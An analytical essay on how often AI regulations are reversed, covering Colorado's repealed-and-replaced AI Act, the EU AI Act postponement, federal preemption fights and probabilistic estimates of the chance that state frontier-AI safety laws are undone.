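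In four cases, a legislature or governing party undid its own measure: the 1988 Medicare law, Canada's fuel charge, Cook County's drink tax and Seattle's employer tax. These are exceptions to the rule that parties defend their own laws. All four measures imposed a tax or charge, which matches Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed.

Who bears the burden of a law seems to affect how opponents undo it more than whether they succeed. In ten of the 23 cases, ordinary people could see how the law burdened them. Opponents won full repeal of five of those laws, nullified two and failed against three. In another ten, the visible burden fell mainly on employers or other companies. Opponents diluted five of those laws, had three replaced and won full repeal of two. A company can live with a rule that exempts it or starts three years later, and its lobbyists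 can negotiate for those changes, whereas a driver who resents a fuel charge wants it repealed. Helmet laws are an exception, because riders felt the burden personally, yet most of the states that gave way exempted adults and kept the rule for young riders.

Being in force offered little protection. Ten of the 12 reversed laws were at least partly in operation, though most had been running for two years or less. Three of the four survivors faced their decisive vote just as early, so a law's age may better explain when opponents attack it than whether they win. Nearly every law in the table had organized defenders, so their presence doesn't separate the two groups either.

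The 52% does not estimate how often repeal drives succeed, since most of these laws are well known because opponents got something. That selection probably also explains why none of the ten laws that mainly burdened companies survived. The count also depends on which measures are treated as separate cases. Treating the mandate penalty as part of the Affordable Care Act gives 11 reversals in 22, while instead adding the Maine and Washington State drink taxes that voters struck down gives 14 in 25.

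Six of the 23 also belong to classes with complete lists, where the rates vary widely. Governments have abolished 13 of 100 carbon prices and one of nine local drink taxes, while 35 of the 47 states with universal helmet laws have repealed or narrowed them at least once. Across the three classes, 49 of 156 were undone, or 31%. Without the helmet laws, the rate is 13%.

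## What has happened to enacted AI laws since 2023

By December 2026, opponents had undone two of the best-known AI measures adopted since 2023. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before anyone had to comply with it. The European Union postponed much of its AI Act, while California's law on the largest AI developers remains in force.

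These measures regulate different companies. Some apply to the handful of companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier models, and try to prevent disasters such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Others apply to automated decisions about consumers, such as which job applicants to reject or how much to charge for insurance. Thousands of employers, lenders and hospitals use software to make such decisions, so these laws can have far more opponents, many of which don't think of themselves as AI companies.

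### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024, with stated reservations. The law covered automated systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes its central duty, which was for developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by these systems. Companies that used the systems had to adopt a risk management policy and assess the systems' impact every year.

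Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators met in a special session in August 2025, failed to agree on a rewrite, and postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including that the law would force the company to promote the state's views on racial justice through its chatbot, Grok. Two weeks later the federal government asked to join the case against Colorado, and the court agreed. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

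Accounts differ on whether a court ruled in the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, but *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. Both could be right if the order paused enforcement without deciding the constitutional claims, as temporary orders usually do.

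The replacement bill, SB 26-189, went from its first committee vote to Polis's signature in nine days. The first committee approved it 5 to 0 on 5 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026), and a second approved it 7 to 0 the next day. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House passed it on 9 May. The House vote was 57 to 6, according to the Colorado House Democrats. Polis signed it on 14 May.

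The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The table compares the main duties in the 2024 law with those in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Duty in the 2024 law | In the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system | Dropped |
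| Adopt a risk management policy | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Dropped |
| Tell the public and the attorney general how developers manage the risk of discrimination | Dropped |
| Give technical information to the companies that use the system | Kept |
| Tell people when a system helps to make a decision about them | Kept |
| Explain an unfavorable decision | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
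| Let people correct wrong data about themselves | Kept |
| Offer human review of an unfavorable decision | Kept, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Keep records for three years | Kept |

The new law also exempts many health care companies from most of its duties, except when they make employment decisions. It treats insurers as compliant if they follow an existing state law on algorithms. Only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure rules and consumer rights. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks a fix is possible. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

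The new law is stricter than the old one in one respect. It voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination through these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026). A software vendor, for example, can no longer use its contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the employer who bought the product.

### A repair or a defeat?

Colorado repealed and replaced its law, which counts as a reversal under the definitions used here, but there is a good case for calling the change a repair. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws and told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive". Legislators had been working on revisions since 2024, long before xAI sued. According to Denver7's *Colorado lawmakers approve rewrite of landmark AI law addressing algorithmic discrimination*, the new bill came from a task force that Polis had convened,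 which included consumers, AI developers and companies that use the developers' products.

Some of the people the first law was meant to protect supported the second. The ACLU of Colorado and a disability coalition testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). Discrimination by an algorithm remains illegal in Colorado, because the new law leaves the state's anti-discrimination statutes in place and does not let companies use complying with the new law as a defense.

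But the legislature removed the duties that businesses had objected to most, which Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) identifies as the broad risk management obligations and the impact assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the replacement had lost "many important safety and testing requirements". The removed duties were meant to make companies find problems before a system turned anyone down, including problems an applicant would never suspect, whereas a right to human review helps people who have already been turned down.

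Support from civil rights groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by May 2026 a court could have struck down the original law, and the alternative to a narrower one might have been no law at all. The near-unanimous votes don't settle whether the change was only a repair, since Congress repealed the 1988 Medicare law with support from both parties too. On balance, supporters saved the rights of individuals, but opponents got rid of the most expensive duties, so calling the change only a repair would understate what business won.

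### Europe postponed one half of its AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024 and in force since that August, regulates both automated decisions and the developers of powerful models. Its "high-risk" rules cover systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Companies must manage the risks of these systems and make sure people oversee them. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

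In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act's duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule that August, but in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The same amendment, the AI omnibus, also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

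The European Commission justified the delay by saying that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. That was true, but the Commission had also cited a practical problem before the second delay to the deforestation law. The high-risk duties had not begun to apply when the EU delayed them, and the same was true of the other European laws when opponents weakened them.

The duties on general-purpose models may have survived because they were already in operation when the Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. Another possible reason is that they fall on few companies, most of them American, so fewer European businesses stood to gain from fighting them. We can't tell from one law which explanation is right. Under the definitions used here, the omnibus counts as delay, though it also expanded the law.

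### The executive order that lasted 14 months

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first US measure to put duties on frontier developers. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had passed that threshold. The order also gave federal agencies dozens of tasks.

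Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to revoke Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and needed only his own signature. Freitas-Groff cites research that found presidents rarely revoke executive orders, but an average over thousands of mostly obscure orders is weak evidence about one that the other party has campaigned against.

The government office that Biden's administration set up to test AI models outlasted the order and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose participation is voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers can now decline to share what the order had required them to report.

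### State laws on frontier developers

No state has repealed a law on frontier developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The largest companies already published safety plans by 2025, so SB 53 mainly required them to continue, and Anthropic endorsed it. Because the law requires little change from them, companies have little reason to lobby for its repeal.

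New York's RAISE Act was similarly scaled back after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act drops the ban on release, follows California's approach more closely and caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

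Counting the New York amendments as a successful attack on an enacted law would be misleading. They technically diluted an enacted law, because they passed after Hochul had signed the bill, but they were the last round of bargaining over whether the state would have a law at all.

Illinois has also enacted SB 315, a law on frontier developers, and Newsom signed more AI bills in September 2026. These laws are too recent to provide much evidence about whether AI laws last.

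In Utah, opponents stopped a frontier AI bill before it became law. HB 286 would have required public safety plans and incident reports from large developers. It passed a House committee without dissent, but *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Four months later, its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

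Opponents of frontier laws have therefore won most of their concessions before enactment. As a result, the surviving laws look more durable than the stricter bills would have been. The comparison with Colorado is also less clear, because Colorado narrowed its broad duties after enacting them, while California and New York narrowed theirs beforehand.

### Federal preemption

Congress could preempt many state AI laws at once, as it did with three states' food labeling laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of that year's Reconciliation Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

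That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Republican leaders had tried to rescue the moratorium with a compromise, but Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support for it. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, even Ted Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it. Congress then passed the bill without the moratorium but with the cuts to clean energy credits, so putting a proposal in a large budget bill does not guarantee that it will pass.

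Republican leaders tried again that November to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding the preemption language to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order criticized Colorado's law by name, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and threatened states with "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. Congress once used highway money in much the same way to make states adopt helmet laws. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes a memo that listed the task force's possible arguments, including that a state law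 unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order did not end any company's duties under state law. It could still make states less willing to keep those laws. The clearest possible example is Colorado, which replaced its law five months after the order but had begun revising it well before.

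The administration cannot go further without Congress or the courts. In March 2026 it published a framework asking Congress to preempt state laws that the administration considered too burdensome. House Republican leaders endorsed it, but Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that any bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had replaced that Act seven weeks earlier. EPIC told the commission that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

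Tech companies want a single national standard. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about adoption. In May 2026, CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

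### From a freeze to a floor

By mid-2026 several AI proposals were already circulating in Congress, including a bill from Blackburn. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then added a draft of their own, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered on 4 June. For three years, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI systems, while letting them regulate how people use the systems. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

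This might have left Colorado's rules on automated decisions largely in place, but it would have put SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers, directly at risk. The draft's federal duties were in some ways stricter than those in either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Congress had passed it, a count of displaced state laws would have included several reversals even though developers faced tougher rules, at least until the federal duties expired after three years.

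In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter objecting to the freeze. They warned that the industry would use the freeze in court against state laws in general.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would create national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting that vary with the size of the developer. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, which are the core of the state frontier laws. It would not affect state laws that protect minors, regulate people who use AI, or aren't specific to AI. The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action as of September.

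The November elections changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Under the new version, California or New York could keep any rule that protects the public better than the federal law does, but companies would have a reason to litigate whether a given state rule does so.

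A Democratic Congress makes a broad freeze on state AI laws unlikely in 2027. But Trump can veto a bill that sets only minimum standards, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are far short of the two-thirds needed to override him, so Congress could easily pass nothing. By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had preempted these laws, and the Justice Department's task force had not won a court ruling with that effect.

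States are meanwhile using their existing powers. On 15 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A state is likely to resist any federal bill that might weaken a lawsuit it is pursuing.

### Ten law-years

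The table shows the number of full months from each law's enactment to its reversal or, if it has not been reversed, to 2 December 2026. It includes a Texas law that requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose their use of AI and bans the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime.

| Instrument | Mainly covers | Enacted | Months | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
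| US executive order on AI | Frontier developers, federal agencies | October 2023 | 14 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Automated decisions | May 2024 | 23 | Repealed and replaced in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Automated decisions, products | June 2024 | 29 | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | Model developers | June 2024 | 29 (same Act) | In force since August 2025 |
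| Texas AI law | Disclosure and harmful uses | June 2025 | 17 | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | September 2025 | 14 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | December 2025 | 11 | Narrowed; begins in January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | May 2026 | 6 | Begins in January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Several uses of AI | 2026 | About 6 | Standing |
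| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 2025–26 session | Under 24 | Standing |

These instruments have a combined exposure of about ten years, counting the EU Act once and leaving out Illinois, whose law would add less than two years. The carbon prices still in force have a combined exposure of about 880 years. Much of the AI total also came before any duty applied, including all 23 months of Colorado's first law.

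The AI laws counted here are the ones that attracted the most attention, so their very high rate of reversal, two in ten law-years, may not be typical. CCIA counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025 alone, which together would add well over 100 law-years. Many state AI bills deal with narrower subjects, such as deepfakes or telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and have less powerful opponents. Among laws on frontier developers, only an executive order has been reversed so far, and one person could revoke it without a vote.

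## Estimating a reversal rate for AI safety laws

California's SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, and New York's RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so any estimate of how long such laws last has to start from older laws and adjust for what makes AI different. The evidence suggests that a US state law that puts safety duties on frontier developers, enacted despite industry opposition, has about a 25% chance of being reversed within ten years. Other defensible inputs give estimates from 9% to 48%.

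### A range from three cases

Opponents have won one of the three major domestic repeal drives in the United States since 1900. We can estimate a range of plausible success rates from that record by starting with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and weighting each rate by how likely the record would be at that rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly one win in three is 3p(1 − p)². This chance is highest when p is one third and falls toward zero as p approaches 0 or 100%.

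The weighted curve is a beta distribution. After k reversals in n cases, its two parameters are k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One reversal in three cases gives a mean of 2/5, or 40%, with 95% of the probability between 7% and 81%.

The mean is higher than one third because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding two cases, one win and one defeat, which matters a lot when there are only three actual cases. Someone who thinks the other evidence is worth two wins and eight defeats could use those as the prior instead. The same record would then give a mean of 3/13, or 23%.

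The estimate also depends on the time limit. Prohibition was repealed 14 years after ratification, so with a ten-year limit, opponents succeeded in none of the three drives. With a uniform prior, the mean estimate of the reversal rate is then 20%, and rates up to 60% are plausible.

### What each reference class gives

The table shows the observed rate for each class, with a 95% range in brackets where one can be calculated from the beta distribution. For drink taxes and AI measures, each year that a law has stood counts as one case. Canada's 11 abolitions of carbon prices are not 11 independent events, so the range for carbon prices runs from the rate outside Canada to the rate inside it.

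| Reference class | Record | Undone within five years | Undone within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal programs, termination only | About 1% a year | 5% | 10% |
| State policies that narrowly passed | Just over a fifth gone after a century | 1% to just over 20% | 2% to just over 20% |
| Carbon prices | 13 of 100 abolished | 6–7% (1–30%) | 12–14% (2–52%) |
| Local drink taxes | 1 repeal in 68 years of operation | 7% (2–33%) | 14% (3–56%) |
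| Major domestic repeal drives | None of 3 won within ten years | 0% (up to 60%) | 0% (up to 60%) |
| The 23 contested laws | 9 reversed within five years, 11 within ten | 39% (22–59%) | 48% (29–67%) |
| Best-known AI measures | 2 reversals in ten law-years | 67% (27–97%) | 89% (46% to over 99%) |

The AI row deserves the least weight. It extrapolates from two events in three years to a decade, and one of the two was an executive order. If none of the 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025 has been undone, adding them lowers the rate to under 2% a year, or less than 17% over ten years.

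Looking only at rules for frontier developers doesn't help much either. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties on general-purpose models have together gone about four and a half law-years without a reversal, which is too short a record to rule out an annual risk of nearly 50%.

The bracketed ranges account only for chance variation in a small sample. They do not account for the 23 contested laws being mostly famous ones, or for the differences between a tax on soft drinks and a law on AI developers. Both are probably bigger sources of error.

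### Combining the evidence

The chance of reversal depends on how often laws meet a repeal drive, how often drives succeed, and how often laws fall without one. As an illustration, suppose that 70% of AI safety laws meet a drive within ten years, 30% of those drives succeed, and 10% of the uncontested laws fall anyway:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.21 + 0.03 = 24%

The next table replaces those round numbers with three sets of inputs drawn from the evidence.

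| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a repeal drive within ten years | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of reversal if there is a drive | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of reversal if there is none | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Reversal within ten years | 9% | 25% | 48% |
| Reversal within five years | 4–7% | 13–20% | 28–39% |

The chance of a drive is high because the opponents are already organized. Leading the Future, a political funding network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections to promote light federal regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Federal preemption could also override a state law that nobody had campaigned against by name, so the chance is 95% in the high case. The low case allows for laws like SB 53, which largely require what the biggest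 developers already do and may not be worth campaigning against.

The high estimate for the success rate of drives is the unadjusted rate among the 23 contested laws. The central estimate is lower because that sample favors well-known cases, which inflates its success rate. It is also slightly below the 34 to 44% of targeted agency rules that Congress canceled in 2017 and 2025, because canceling a rule takes only a simple majority. The low estimate is slightly below the 20% mean from the three major drives.

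The estimate for laws without organized opponents uses the reversal rates of carbon prices outside Canada (2% in ten years) and federal programs (10%). Both groups include some policies that faced organized opponents, so even these rates may be too high.

The five-year figures are ranges because the timing of reversals is uncertain. If the yearly risk were constant, just over half of the reversals within ten years would come in the first five. But among the contested laws, nine of the 11 reversals within ten years came in the first five.

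The estimate depends far more on the success rate of repeal drives than on the other two inputs. In the central case, raising that rate by ten percentage points adds eight points to the estimate. The same increase in the chance of a drive adds only 2.5 points, and the same increase in the reversal rate for uncontested laws adds two. Better evidence about failed repeal drives would therefore improve the estimate most.

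The estimate is for a single law, and the risks to several state laws are linked. If ten states had similar laws and each law faced a 25% risk of reversal, two or three might be reversed at different times, or a single federal statute might displace all ten. The expected number of reversals, calculated in advance, would be the same either way.

### Does AI belong above or below the central figure?

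Most AI safety laws don't pay anyone, so they lack the kind of defenders that subsidies and Medicaid created for the Affordable Care Act. A law that requires independent audits might create some, because auditing firms would gain from keeping it. The state laws in force on frontier developers have not yet created much of an auditing industry.

The opponents are also rich and can threaten to leave. At a December 2026 panel reported by Keith, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state requirements could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. That threat is weaker against California than against a small state, because a developer would lose far more by leaving California than by publishing a safety plan.

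Laws attacked before they took effect were reversed less often than other contested laws, so the fact that opponents often attack early is a weaker argument for a high reversal rate than it seems. Of the 23 contested laws, six were not yet in force when opponents attacked, and two of those were reversed. Ten of the other 17, which were at least partly in force or had an uncertain start, were also reversed. Opponents delayed or diluted the remaining four laws that were not yet in force, so a law that has not started seems more exposed to postponement than to repeal.

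Public opinion favors the laws for now, but that may not protect them. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Yet most states dropped universal helmet laws even though about four in five people supported them. Attention could also hurt the laws as well as help them, because Freitas-Groff found that policies with more news coverage persisted slightly less.

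The split among developers is probably better protection. Public First, a group funded partly by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, says it spent more than $63 million on candidates who favor stricter rules. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who helped write California's. A larger share of Leading the Future's candidates won (41 of 48), but NDTV Profit notes that many of them were running in safe seats.

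Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat is evidence of the opponents' strength, but it did not undo the law, which is still due to start in January 2027.

Companies that already comply have less to gain from repeal, although this did not prevent deep cuts to the EU's due diligence law. New incidents could help the laws' supporters more. NDTV Profit links the growth of public concern during 2026 partly to a series of AI-enabled hacks. But an accident does not automatically strengthen a law. Congress did not restore the bank rules it had loosened in 2018, even after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

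These considerations suggest a risk of reversal somewhat below 25% for a modest transparency law like SB 53, at least while Democrats control Congress. The risk for a law with costly duties, such as one that lets the state block a model's release, should be closer to the high case.

The stricter law can still be the better choice even if it is more likely to be reversed. Suppose it would do three times as much good as a modest law while in force, and that reversal would destroy all of the benefit. With a 48% risk of reversal, its expected value is 3 × 0.52, or about 1.6, compared with about 0.9 for a modest law with a 9% risk. It is harder to judge whether the stricter law can pass at all.

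### If only the next few years matter

Many people expect AI to change so quickly that a law's effect in its tenth year will hardly matter. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told the same December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. He was objecting to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws. If he is right, a temporary freeze could do nearly as much damage as a permanent one.

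If only the first three years count, a repeal in year eight doesn't matter. But organized opponents tend to move quickly, since all nine contested laws that were undone within five years were undone within three. If AI laws follow the same pattern, about 20% would be undone within three years in the central case, compared with 8% if the risk were the same every year.

The broader studies give less support to the idea that laws are most at risk in their first years. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that programs are most vulnerable during their first decade, which does not single out the first few years. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk to federal agencies rises before it falls. But those studies mostly reflect politicians learning about a program or a new party taking power, and an industry that lost the vote on a law does not have to wait for either before trying to undo it.

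A delay also removes a much larger share of a law's operating time when the horizon is short. Suppose a law's duties start one year after enactment. Over ten years the law would operate for nine, so a one-year postponement loses 11% of its operating time. If only the first three years matter, it would operate for two, and the same postponement loses half. The EU's 16-month delay to its high-risk rules doesn't count as a reversal, but it could matter more than many repeals to someone with a three-year horizon.

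### How much of a law survives its reversal

Some reversals leave part of a law's effect in place. To estimate the expected loss, we can multiply the probability of each outcome by the share of the effect it removes, then add the results.

Of the ten contested laws whose costs fell mainly on companies, opponents got two fully repealed, three replaced and five diluted. Applying those proportions to the central estimate of 25% gives a 10% chance of full repeal, a 15% chance of replacement and a 25% chance of dilution or delay.

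| Outcome within ten years | Probability | Share of effect kept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repeal or nullification | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement or preemption | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| Dilution or delay | 25% | 70% (assumed) | 17.5% |
| No major change | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | | 76.5% |

The expected loss is therefore 23.5% of the law's effect. This estimate treats a repealed law as though it had never operated, which is right for Seattle's first employer tax but overstates the loss for a law that operated for several years before it was repealed.

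The 60% comes from Colorado, whose 2026 law kept six of the ten main duties in its 2024 law. But this count gives every duty equal weight. Someone who values the dropped preventive duties most might estimate that only 20% of the original law's effect survived, while someone who thinks notice, explanations and human review provide most of the benefit might estimate 80%.

Choosing between the pessimistic and optimistic judgments changes the estimate for Colorado alone by a factor of four. The choice matters less in the table because replacement has a probability of only 15%. The law's expected retained value is 70.5% under the pessimistic judgment and 79.5% under the optimistic one. Neither figure accounts for the 11-month delay between the original law's first start date and the replacement's.

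Experience after January 2027 could narrow the disagreement. If many people ask for human review and companies often change their decisions, the surviving rights are worth a lot. If hardly anyone asks, the dropped duties probably mattered more.

Federal preemption could even strengthen public protection. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers anywhere in the country that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its revised version would expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. But supporters of regulation disagree about such bargains. When the earlier draft appeared in June, Roll Call reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

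Suppose half of the 15% chance of replacement comes from a possible federal law worth 120% of the state law it displaces. The expected retained value then rises from 76.5% to 81%, even though the chance of reversal is still 25%.

### Opposition that would have formed anyway

Some advocates worry that passing a law early will provoke a backlash. Early passage does harm only to the extent that it creates opposition that would not otherwise have formed. A 25% risk of reversal is not a measure of that harm, because when a law is reversed, the public has often had some years of benefit and is back where it would have been without the law.

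Suppose a law has an 80% chance of facing a repeal drive if it passes now and a 60% chance if it passes later. In the central case, a drive raises the risk of reversal by 25 points, from 5% to 30%. Passing the law now therefore adds 0.2 × 25, or five points, to its overall risk of reversal, which rises from 20% to 25%. If the industry would have fought just as hard later, passing early adds nothing. If no drive would have formed without early passage, it adds 20 points.

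Most of the evidence suggests that opponents of AI laws start fighting them before they pass. The White House objected to Utah's frontier AI bill before the legislature could pass it, much as gig companies prepared their campaign against AB 5 while it was still a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a committee hearing two months before asking the governor to veto it.

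Enactment can still provoke a response. Trump's December 2025 order criticized Colorado's law by name, and food manufacturers accepted a national label only after Vermont's law passed. Freitas-Groff found some signs that passing a policy leads to a reaction, but the effect was small. He looked only for reactions against the same policy, so he would have missed an industry that responded by blocking similar laws elsewhere.

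That kind of response could be the largest downside of passing a law early. In California, for example, the industry won a ban on new local drink taxes only after several cities had adopted them. For AI, suppose that one early law raises the chance of federal preemption by two percentage points and that preemption would destroy five laws of equal value. The expected loss is 0.02 × 5, or 10% of the value of one law. The two-point figure is a guess, but a small increase in the chance of preemption can matter more than the risk to the early law itself, because preemption would destroy several laws at once.

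The loss from waiting is easier to estimate. Over a fixed ten-year period, passing a law three years later gives up 30% of its possible benefit. In the central case, reversal and dilution together remove only 23.5% of the benefit, so waiting would do more harm than good even if it removed every risk to the law. In the high case, the same method gives a loss of about 45%, and waiting would have to cut that loss by more than half to be worthwhile.

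Those comparisons favor waiting by assuming the later bill is certain to pass. But they also count against waiting, since three years is a smaller share of the benefit if a law would have lasted for decades. They leave out harm to other laws too, so an advocate who fears national preemption could still have a good reason to hold back.

### What campaign funders have assumed

Published forecasts of how often AI laws will be reversed are hard to find. Charities that fund policy campaigns more often assume that a win brings a policy forward by a fixed number of years. *Taxing Tobacco* reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy assumed three years for a tobacco tax in Indonesia. Freitas-Groff cites an analysis that assumed four years for each ballot initiative, and another that credited the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, with bringing US coal plant rules forward by 18 months.

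If a victory's effect fades at a constant rate of h a year, it lasts about 1/h years on average. An average of three years therefore implies a rate of about 33% a year. Five years, which Freitas-Groff says is the usual assumption, implies 20%. The central estimate of the reversal rate for AI laws is about 2.8% a year, which would mean an average of about 35 years if reversal were the only way the effect could end.

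The funders did not necessarily expect that many repeals, because a campaign's effect also ends when the same policy would have passed without it. If a state has a 20% chance each year of adopting a similar AI law anyway, adding the 2.8% reversal risk gives a combined annual rate of 22.8%, and the campaign's effect would last a little over four years on average. Assuming a short period can therefore be reasonable for a law that many people are trying to pass, even if repeal is rare.

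Freitas-Groff estimates that successfully proposing a policy has an effect about 50% larger than passing one that is already on the ballot, because many policies make no progress unless a particular group takes them up. This suggests that funders should credit more years to an organization that starts a campaign nobody else would have run than to one that helps pass a popular bill.

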